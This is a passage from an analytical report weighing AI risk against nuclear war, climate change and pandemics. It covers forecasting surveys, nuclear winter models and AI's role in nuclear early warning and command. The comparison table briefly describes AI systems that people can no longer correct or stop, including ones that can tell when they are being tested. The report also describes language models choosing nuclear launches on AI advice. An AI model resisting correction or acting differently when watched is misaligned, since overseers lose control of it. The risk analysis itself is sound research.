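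She is right about the survey, but the 10% figure also had another source. Ball reported that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. A record of past deaths is also a poor guide to rare disasters. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet people who see AI as a distraction still rightly count nuclear war among the gravest dangers.

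### Testing whether extinction talk crowds out other concerns

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the distraction argument into two claims. The first is that talk of extinction has some effect, such as more hype and investment, and the second is that this effect draws effort away from present harms. Either claim could be false. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction, rather than the fear causing the investment. Companies that attract more money could also still work on present harms, especially if those harms threaten their reputation.

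Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect public concern. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans, and registered their hypotheses beforehand. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second, they rated how likely each harm was and how great its impact would be, and in the third they rated all three.

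Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, but it did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where the extinction headlines reduced the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many hypotheses tested, that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the estimate was instead a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

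This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget AI's present harms. It is much weaker evidence about climate change, nuclear weapons and disease, because the article's main results concern AI alone, although the surveys also asked about the importance of other social issues. People can also rate every danger as serious, while a minister with limited time has to choose among them. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

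*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to doubt that talk of extinction has captured the public's attention. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when campaigners describe immediate harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure.

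Officials and funders may respond differently from the public. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can leave out documented social and environmental harms. The review accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulation an open question.

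There is especially little evidence on whether concern about AI draws money away from the older dangers. Marcus estimates that people who warn of AI doom have raised close to a billion dollars, and perhaps more. Even if he is right, that money was diverted only if the donors would otherwise have spent it on the older dangers. Some of it may help with both AI and the older dangers, since people worried about AI also fund work on pandemics. A better test would be to track the same donors and government budgets over several years, to see whether spending on climate change, arms control and disease fell as spending on AI risk rose.

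### The four views compared

Many people combine parts of these views, so the table shows each in its purest form.

| View | Main danger | Role of AI | First policy priority | Finding that would count most against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force multiplier | People using weapons and diseases that already exist | Makes attacks and mistakes easier, faster or larger | Guard arsenals, laboratories and critical systems | AI causes grave harm in ordinary use without a human attacker or a known weapon |
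| Loss of control | AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop | Is itself the source of the danger | Restrain development until control is reliable | Very capable systems remain correctable for years, even when they cannot tell that anyone is testing them |
| Remedy | Older dangers that continue for lack of better protection | Supplies vaccines, clean energy, warning and help with diplomacy | Speed up protective uses and prepare institutions to adopt them | AI produces effective protections, but deaths and risks hardly fall because few people use them |
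| Distraction | Climate change, nuclear weapons and disease | Draws attention and money away from proven measures | Fund those measures now | Support for work on the older dangers holds steady or grows as spending on AI risk rises |

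## How large are the older dangers on their own?

All four views depend partly on how dangerous nuclear war, climate change and pandemics would be without advanced AI. Researchers can use physical models to estimate how many people a particular war or amount of warming would kill, but not how likely that war is. For probabilities, people rely on the judgement of experts and forecasters, who disagree widely.

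### Nuclear war, from burning cities to lost harvests

The heat of a nuclear explosion can ignite buildings and vegetation kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires among the rubble. If there is enough to burn, separate fires may merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upwards. The soot's effect on the climate depends heavily on how high it goes. Rain clears it from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but it can stay for years in the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather. Black soot absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which makes it rise further. The land beneath it cools quickly and rainfall changes.

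Xia, Robock and colleagues (*Nature Food*, 2022) ran climate, crop and fishery models in sequence for nuclear wars of different sizes. They assumed that countries would stop trading food, and that each would share out its food so that as many people as possible got just enough to survive. They counted the people left without food at the end of the second year.

| War | Weapons | Soot in the upper atmosphere | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
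|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, small | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, medium | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 million tonnes | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan, large | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

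Fifteen kilotons is about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The world's crops supply about 7% fewer calories over the five years after the smallest war, and about 90% fewer by the third or fourth year after the largest. Famine causes at least nine out of ten deaths in every row, many of them in countries that took no part in the war.

Some of the assumptions make these numbers too high, since countries might go on trading and farmers might plant hardier crops. People could also eat the grain that now feeds animals, though the team found that this would help little after a large war. But the models leave out radioactive fallout, damage to crops from a thinner ozone layer, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, and these omissions make the numbers too low.

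The main scientific dispute is about the table's soot column, which determines every figure to its right except the direct deaths. In 2018 Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, simulated the fire from one of the explosions in a small war between India and Pakistan. Most of the simulated soot stayed too low to cool the world for long. Robock and two colleagues objected that the simulated district resembled an American suburb, with far less to burn than a dense Asian city, and that the simulation stopped before the fire had finished. In 2020 a team at Lawrence Livermore, the other main US weapons laboratory, found that the soot rose high enough to cool the climate for several years only if there was plenty of fuel.

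Congress asked for an independent review, which appeared in June 2025 as the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee examined each step between the explosion and the effects on society, and found that uncertainty accumulates along the way. It did no modelling of its own and gave no death toll. The fires were among the least understood steps. Researchers know much less about what would burn in a modern city than in a forest, and the great urban fires of the past may be poor guides because building materials and safety standards have changed. Nobody knows how rubble would burn compared with standing buildings, or how much soot rain would remove as the smoke rose. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as still divided after the review.

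The committee also proposed four hypothetical wars for future modellers to study, using 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. It thought states would probably use about half of their arsenals, whereas some earlier researchers had assumed they would use all of them. Its largest war is therefore less than half the size of the one used to estimate 5.3 billion deaths. Deaths would not fall in proportion, because they also depend on how many warheads hit cities, and because the cooling levels off once the smoke is thick enough. But the smaller war suggests that five billion deaths is nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

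Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* cites satellite observations of smoke from the 2017 Canadian forest fires rising by itself deep into the stratosphere. This confirms an important part of the theory of nuclear winter, but does not show whether burning cities would produce such plumes, or how many.

Even the worst case in the table would leave survivors, especially in the Southern Hemisphere, where the cooling would be milder. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues accept in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), a RAND study for the US Department of Homeland Security, that severe ecological damage could result in extinction, but the RAND team that looked for extinction scenarios in 2025 thought survivors much more likely. Nobody has published a model in which the last few million people die. Their deaths would require a further failure that current models do not cover, such as a lasting inability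 to farm.

None of this gives the chance of a nuclear war. Willis and colleagues report estimates for this century that run from negligible to more than 80%, and the historical record can't narrow that range much. Suppose the chance were 3% a year. The world would still have had about an 8% chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without a nuclear war, so the peace so far does not rule this rate out. If the same rate continued, a war before 2100 would be about 90% likely. At 0.1% a year, the chance would be only about 7%. The long peace is evidence against the higher rate, but it can't establish whether the true rate is 0.1% or 1%. Near misses add some information. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a three-year project that reported in October 2026, counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams.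 But turning such a count into a probability requires judging how close each call came to nuclear war.

### Warming, from likely to extreme

How hot the world gets depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit and how strongly the climate responds. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimated in 2021 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by about 3°C. It considered 2.5°C to 4°C likely and could not rule out 5°C. A projection such as the UN's 2.8°C by 2100 is therefore the middle of a range, and the same emissions would cause considerably more warming if the climate is more sensitive than estimated.

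Willis and colleagues put the chance of warming above 4°C at less than 1%. They think warming of 2°C is likely and would be catastrophic for some places but not for the world as a whole. Congress had asked for an assessment of the next 30 years, and the researchers warn that temperature projections become less certain in later decades, so their estimate for 4°C is a weak guide to the twenty-second century.

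Extreme heat is the most direct way for warming to kill people. Sweating cools the body less well in humid air, so scientists combine heat and humidity in a single measure, the wet-bulb temperature. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, even a healthy person resting in the shade would die within hours, and recent laboratory experiments suggest that the danger begins several degrees lower. Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, calculated that about 7°C of global warming would push some regions past the 35°C limit. Warming of 11°C or 12°C would expand those regions to include the places where most people now live.

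Those numbers are the main reason most researchers doubt that heat alone could cause extinction. Even at 12°C, cooler regions would remain. The warming would also take generations, which gives people time to move, though many would suffer or die in the process. The climate chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* applies a threshold of about two billion deaths, a quarter of humanity. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes its finding that no published study suggests a single event that deadly, and that even the deaths over a whole century would not reach the threshold. Pielke, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, concludes that climate change is not an existential risk.

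That conclusion has two weaknesses. First, the chapter argues that no *single* mechanism would be enough, but people who fear collapse mostly worry about several acting together, including through war. Second, the lack of published studies is partly due to a lack of research. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp and colleagues, 2022) complained that scientists had neglected warming above 3°C and its worst consequences. *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) reports that the Lancet commission takes a middle position, regarding climate change as a real extinction risk, but only in later centuries.

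The choice of threshold also makes climate change look small. If warming killed 10 million people a year for 75 years, the total would be 750 million, far more than died in both world wars. But forecasters who count only disasters that kill 10% of humanity within five years would leave it out, because no five-year period would include more than 50 million deaths, about 0.6% of humanity. Slow harm on that scale could still deserve more money than a sudden catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. This is part of the distraction side's objection to ranking dangers by their worst case.

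### What past pandemics can and cannot show

Disease has a longer and worse record than the other two dangers. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in about five years. After 1492, epidemics combined with war and enslavement killed most of the population of the Americas. The influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, between 2% and 3% of everyone alive. The WHO attributes about 15 million deaths to COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, or roughly 0.2% of the world's population. To meet the forecasters' 10% threshold, a pandemic would have to kill about four times as large a share of the population as the 1918 influenza did.

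Smaller pandemics are much easier to predict. Health Policy Watch's *World Can Halve Premature Deaths by 2050, Lancet Commission Reports* says that an earlier Lancet commission, on investment in health, put the chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 at 23% within a decade. That is about 2.6% a year, and if the rate stayed constant, the chance over 25 years would be about even.

It is hard to use these events to estimate the risk of very rare ones because there have been so few large pandemics, and one new disaster can change the estimate a great deal. Conditions have also changed. A virus can now cross the world in a day and people live closer together, but doctors have vaccines, antibiotics and genetic sequencing. The medieval death toll is a poor guide to what plague would do in a city with working hospitals.

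Extinction risk is also hard to estimate from the historical record, because nobody would be left to study a disease that had killed everyone. Anyone looking back would find that humanity had survived, however dangerous the past had been. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) tried to get around this problem by using the length of human history. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be very unlikely if natural causes combined had a high chance of ending the species in any one year. They concluded that the annual chance is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000.

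This reassurance applies only to natural disease. Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more frequent, but little evidence for estimating the risk from engineered pathogens or laboratory accidents. Forecasters have to rely on judgement for engineered pandemics, including any that AI might help someone cause, because no one has ever released a pathogen designed to spread and kill as widely as possible.

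### Five attempts to put the dangers side by side

Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, published the best-known estimates in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, and attributed most of it to AI. His definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent oppression as well as extinction. Ord presented the numbers as his own rough judgement and warned that some could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

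Two years later, a larger group made estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some on particular dangers and some on existential risk in general. They made forecasts, read each other's reasoning and tried to change each other's minds, with money for those who succeeded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few succeeded. By the end, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

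Willis and colleagues describe the likelihood of each danger where they can and grade the evidence for it, though they deliberately did not focus on probabilities. For asteroids, the evidence supports an estimate of about one globally devastating impact every 10 million years. For AI, they found little data and little rigorous modelling, and called the likelihood deeply uncertain.

The Lancet commission used a public health measure of harm, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains that the commission compared a plausible best future with a plausible worst one for each threat between 2025 and 2100. The difference between the two is the harm that policy might still prevent. COVID-19 has taken about 500 million years of healthy life,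 and 17 threats could each take at least a billion.

The table gives these figures alongside those from the expert panel's survey of May and June 2026. Only figures with the same threshold and end date are comparable.

| Source | What counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Extinction or permanent loss of humanity's potential | About 2020 to 2120 | All causes 1 in 6; AI 1 in 10; engineered pandemics 1 in 30; nuclear war 1 in 1,000; climate change 1 in 1,000; natural pandemics 1 in 10,000 |
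| Forecasting Research Institute, tournament: catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2022 to 2100 | Experts 20%; superforecasters 9% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, tournament: extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2022 to 2100 | Experts 6%; superforecasters 1% |
| Willis and colleagues | Serious harm to civilisation worldwide, or extinction | Next 30 years | No overall probability; risk rising for nuclear war, pandemics and climate change; too uncertain to say how far for AI |
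| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2026 to 2100 | If AI progress is rapid: all causes 15%, AI 10%. If it is slow: AI 2% |
| Lancet commission | At least a billion healthy years that policy could save | 2025 to 2100 | 17 threats; nuclear war and malicious AI could also cause extinction |

Forecasters rank the dangers differently. Ord considered engineered pandemics about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to end humanity's prospects. The superforecasters in the tournament considered nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction (0.074% against 0.01%). Their different definitions can't explain a reversal that large. The two sides disagree about whether an engineered disease could reach everyone.

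For catastrophes short of extinction, the superforecasters thought nuclear war was the greatest danger. They gave it a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, about twice the chance they gave AI. The experts put AI first, at 12%, and nuclear war second, at 8%. The two groups' estimates differed by only a factor of two for nuclear war, where they had physical models and history to draw on, but by almost a factor of six for AI.

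The Lancet commission adds less new evidence than its headlines suggested. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) points out that the commission's estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 come from the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters put the chance at 0.4% and AI experts put it at 3%. These estimates cannot confirm the earlier judgements because they are the same judgements, and they predate ChatGPT. Cribb gives a collective figure of 10%, which does not match the numbers Anderson took from the report.

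The commission adds a comparison with ordinary ill health. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports that malicious AI could lead to the loss of about 10.4 billion healthy years by 2100, but notes that this is theoretical because no such event has happened on a global scale. Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity’s Future* reports that holding warming to 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C would save about 1.89 billion healthy years. The figure for obesity is higher than both, at 23 billion in Anderson's account.

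The ranking of AI above climate change is fragile. Suppose that in an extinction each of eight billion people would lose 40 healthy years, or 320 billion in total. With the superforecasters' probability of 0.4%, the expected loss is about 1.3 billion years, less than the commission's figure for climate change. With the experts' 3%, it is 9.6 billion, five times the climate figure. The commission's method is different, but any average that includes extinction will depend heavily on a small probability that nobody can measure. The climate and obesity figures rest on much firmer data about how people fall ill and die.

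### Why the panel attributes two-thirds of the risk to AI

The Forecasting Research Institute took each member of its expert panel's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe and divided it by their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributes 67% of the risk by 2100 to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

The institute calculated the share of the total risk that each forecaster attributed to AI, then took the median of those shares. Dividing the median answers can give a different result. For example, if three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 1%, 8% and 9%, and the chance of one from any cause at 10%, 12% and 30% respectively, the median answers are 8% and 12%, and dividing them gives a share of 67%. But the forecasters' individual shares are 10%, 67% and 30%, so the median share is 30%. In the panel's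 rapid scenario, both methods give two-thirds, because the median answers were 10% for AI and 15% for all causes.

The share rises only because of AI, since the risk from other causes stays at about 5%. In the slow scenario, the experts give an AI catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030 and a 1% chance by 2050. In the rapid scenario, they give it a 1% chance by 2030 and a 5% chance by 2050. They therefore expect about half of this century's AI risk in the rapid scenario to come before 2050, a period for which governments are already making decisions.

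Many who expected rapid progress to be more dangerous, including optimists, said it leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. Those who attributed a smaller share of the risk to AI argued that nuclear war and natural pandemics are substantial dangers with or without AI. Some also expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into imposing protections before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

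Those who attributed a larger share to AI saw it as part of every route to disaster, so the size of that share depends partly on how disasters are labelled. If a faulty program convinced a president that missiles were coming, and a billion people died in the war that followed, one forecaster might record an AI catastrophe and another a nuclear one, even if both had given the event the same probability. The more disasters people count as AI disasters, the larger AI's share becomes, even if the world is no more dangerous. The 67% therefore does not mean that nuclear weapons and disease account for only a third of the danger. On the force-multiplier view, they are involved in much of the AI share, so removing the warheads would reduce that share too.

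### What a forecast is worth before anyone can check it

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who discovered them, doubted that their skill would extend much further. The tournament's main questions resolve in 2100, and forecasters who correctly predicted extinction could not be rewarded because nobody would be alive.

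Humanity's survival to 2100 would hardly help to decide who was right, because both sides considered it very likely. The superforecaster who gave extinction a 1% chance gave survival 99%, and the expert who gave extinction 6% gave survival 94%. Survival would therefore favor the superforecaster by a factor of 99/94, or about 1.05. Someone who considered the two equally credible in 2022 would move only to about 51% against 49%.

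How the question is asked can matter more than any of this. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. The odds version also included examples of very unlikely events, which may explain some of the difference. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be weaker among experts, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a hundredth of the effect would be larger than the disagreement between the two groups.

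The participants were not typical either. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that takes existential risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear weapons, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from general outlook rather than knowledge of any one field. The participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates for all the risks. The institute is testing whether that skill is an early sign of accuracy, but has not yet shown that it is.

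Short-term questions partly test how reliable these forecasts are. When the institute scored the first of them in 2025, both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI did reach that standard by then. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, at least where those estimates assumed slow progress, but it is much weaker evidence about how dangerous a capable AI would be. Across all the questions scored so far, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the people most worried about extinction did neither better nor worse than the rest.

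Events that are serious but common enough to observe would provide more useful tests. The 2026 panel considered one such event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gives it a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both think that, if it happens at all, there is an even chance of it happening by 2035, most likely through errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. A decade without such an event would be modest evidence against their view of AI. Even if one did happen, it would be weak evidence about the chance of a disaster that kills 800 million people, because whether harm reaches that scale depends mostly on the ability of governments and ordinary people to react.

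## Does AI make nuclear war more likely?

Nobody can measure the yearly chance of a nuclear war precisely enough to tell whether AI has changed it. But researchers can identify the steps where AI might enter a nuclear decision, from the first sensor reading to the order to fire, and test how people and programs behave at those steps.

### From sensor to order

A missile launch gives off intense heat, which infrared satellites can detect within about a minute. Ground radars pick up the missile some minutes later, when it rises above their horizon. Because radar doesn't depend on heat, it gives officers an independent check on the satellites. If both show an attack, the warning centre alerts senior commanders, who brief the head of state and present prepared options. In the United States, the president alone decides. The order then goes out in code to crews in silos, submarines and aircraft,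 who confirm that it is genuine before they fire.

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast can take less than half that. The US president might have ten minutes or less to decide how to respond. Both countries keep the option of launching on warning, which means firing their land-based missiles before the incoming ones can destroy them. A false alarm could therefore start a nuclear war.

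Nuclear forces have used automation for decades. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) lists early warning, targeting and launch control among the areas where it already had small roles. The Soviet Union went furthest, with a system called Dead Hand that may still operate in some form. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that once officials had switched the system on, it monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked whether its link to the leadership still worked. If the link was dead, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who had to take the last step.

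AI could be used at almost any step before a launch decision. Warning officers could use it to tell missiles from other objects, and intelligence analysts could use it to look for signs that a rival is preparing an attack. Staff could ask it to draft options during a crisis and predict how the enemy would respond to each, or use it in peacetime to match weapons to targets and run wargames. In *PONI Live Debate*, held by the Washington think tank CSIS, one speaker argued that AI suits nearly all of nuclear command except the automatic release of weapons without human supervision. Most nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of launch decisions, but the person giving the order could still depend on AI for everything they know about the attack. For this reason, science advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025), a US non-profit, worry that keeping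 a human in the loop may be necessary but not enough.

### What people did with false alarms

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Light reflecting off clouds had triggered the false alarm, according to Lawfare. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported a malfunction, though he later said he had been far from certain.

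American officers faced similar alarms. In November 1979 data from a training exercise got into the live warning computers, which showed a massive Soviet attack. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused the system to report changing numbers of incoming missiles. Both times officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no launch. In 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and the warning reached President Yeltsin before officers saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia. In October 1962 a Soviet submarine captain near Cuba seems to have considered firing a nuclear torpedo while American ships dropped small charges around him. By most accounts a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

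In these cases people consulted a second source of information, or asked whether the supposed attack made sense. A program given only the faulty data could have done neither. But every false alarm on record ended without nuclear war, so we can't tell from them how often human judgment would fail. People also sometimes reject correct information. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected the identification.

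### False or misleading warnings

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning program would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, or about 0.4% a year. Suppose also that the program never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on only 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. On average, it would raise ten false alarms for every real one, so any given alarm would have about a 9% chance of being real. During a grave crisis, when the chance of an attack on a single day might be 1 in 1,000, that figure would rise to about 91%.

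*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) identifies judging whether a launch is a genuine threat as AI's main weakness. AI may be good at detecting launches, but sensor readings could be identical in two different political situations, and telling them apart requires an understanding of politics and military affairs that AI may lack.

Better software could still help a great deal. If it cut false alarms by 90% in the example, the chance that an alarm on an ordinary day was real would rise from 9% to 50%. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Agahi writes that software could also compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or search sensor readings for patterns that indicate broken equipment, which has caused several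 false alarms.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that there are no examples of a real nuclear attack to train such a program on, and that protecting AI against the false signals FAS warns about has proved very difficult. AI can also mislead leaders from outside the warning system. According to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, Erin Dumbacher warned in *Foreign Affairs* that a deepfake, a convincing false video or recording, could persuade a leader that an enemy was about to strike first.

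A fake video can't put missiles on a radar screen, so separate sources of warning remain a strong defence. AI could weaken that defence if it merged the sources. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence data and finds connections that analysts might miss. Combining the data could expose an error in one source. But if officers saw only the combined assessment, they could no longer check each sensor separately, as their predecessors did in 1979 and 1980.

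### Deference to machine advice

An undergraduate thesis tested how an AI adviser might affect someone in Petrov's position. Its 113 participants faced five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 25 warning indicators and less than two minutes to decide whether to strike first. Some also received a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI system. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators gave little cause for alarm, but the supposed AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

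Of the people who had seen the AI perform well, 31.4% launched nuclear weapons, compared with 8.8% without AI advice and 9.1% of those who had earlier seen the AI make an obvious mistake. This suggests that letting officers see a program fail badly during training could be a simple precaution.

The experiment was small, so the 31.4% was only about a dozen people. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and none received the same bad advice from a human analyst, so some may have deferred to anyone who sounded authoritative.

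Kahn and colleagues did include human advisers, and their participants were closer to the people who would make these decisions. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of their wings and tail. The cadets had seconds to answer, then received advice from what they believed was either an algorithm or an analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022. On the easier images, which anyone could check, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for other differences.

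Both groups made the opposite error far more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials. Some may have been confident in their first answer rather than suspicious of the algorithm, but the result still counts against the idea that military personnel will do whatever a machine recommends. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is a sensible basis for deciding how much to trust it.

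Identifying a wing shape is very different from deciding whether a nuclear attack has begun. An officer on a real warning shift may have watched a program perform correctly for years, and Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A program that rarely raises false alarms deserves more trust, but officers may find its rare mistakes the hardest to catch.

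Adding a second program to check the first may not solve this. The thesis also tested two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on its crises, ten times under each condition. Neither launched in the final crisis without AI advice. With advice from a system that had been reliable, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. If one program's output feeds into another, officers may see several systems give the same answer and not realise that all of them are repeating one mistake.

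### Less time to decide

AI could shorten the early stages of a crisis, when leaders still have days to talk, though it can't shorten the half hour an intercontinental missile takes to reach its target. Kahn and colleagues report that in the war the United States and Israel fought against Iran in 2026, American commanders used an AI system called Maven to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. Agahi cites a strike in that war as an example of the danger of acting on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. The strike hit an elementary school in Minab on 28 February and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

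Programs that react to each other can also act faster than people can intervene. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but the destruction from a nuclear strike could not be reversed.

The comparison is limited because traders had given their programs permission to act and nuclear commanders have not. AI might even give people more time to decide after a warning. If analysts needed five minutes to assess a warning and a program needed one, the president could have four more minutes to think. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, expects AI used in intelligence to detect signs of change long before a human analyst could, giving leaders earlier warning, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Leaders might use that time to check and negotiate,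 or to act before the enemy does, depending on military procedures and how threatened they feel.

Some strategists think people will soon be too slow to respond to hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles. A few have proposed an American version of Dead Hand. It would reassure a president that retaliation was certain, which might remove the pressure to launch on warning, but a fault in the system could start a nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz find that nearly all scholars, including those relatively optimistic about automation, see substantial risk in removing people from the decision.

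### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A second-strike force deters an attack because the attacker expects some of the force to survive and strike back. Submarines survive by hiding in the ocean, and mobile missiles by moving between hiding places on land. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials discuss whether future AI could make the oceans transparent. A program might find a submarine's faint traces in readings from thousands of sensors, or follow missile trucks through satellite images taken hours apart. Navies keep their detection abilities secret, so outsiders can't tell how close anyone is to making the oceans transparent.

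To prevent nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy every weapon the other side could retaliate with. Suppose a state has four missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all four is about 66%, so there is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one survives with dozens of warheads. Against 100 mobile launchers, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each would destroy them all only 37% of the time. These figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A breakthrough that exposed one submarine might expose the rest, making a disarming strike more likely to work. But seawater still blocks most signals, the attacker needs sensors in the right places, and the defender can move and use decoys.

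Fear of such tracking could be dangerous long before the tracking worked. A state that doubted its submarines would survive might build more warheads, keep its missiles on higher alert or let junior officers launch them. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes American interest in operations "left of launch", which use AI to predict a missile launch and disable the missile first. A state that moves its mobile missiles out of their bases for safety may look like it is preparing to fire them, so a wrong prediction could lead to an attack on a country that was only protecting itself.

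The defender can also use AI, for example to find which routes make its launchers easy to track. That would help protect its second-strike forces, but it would also make them harder for arms inspectors to count.

### Threats backed by automatic launch

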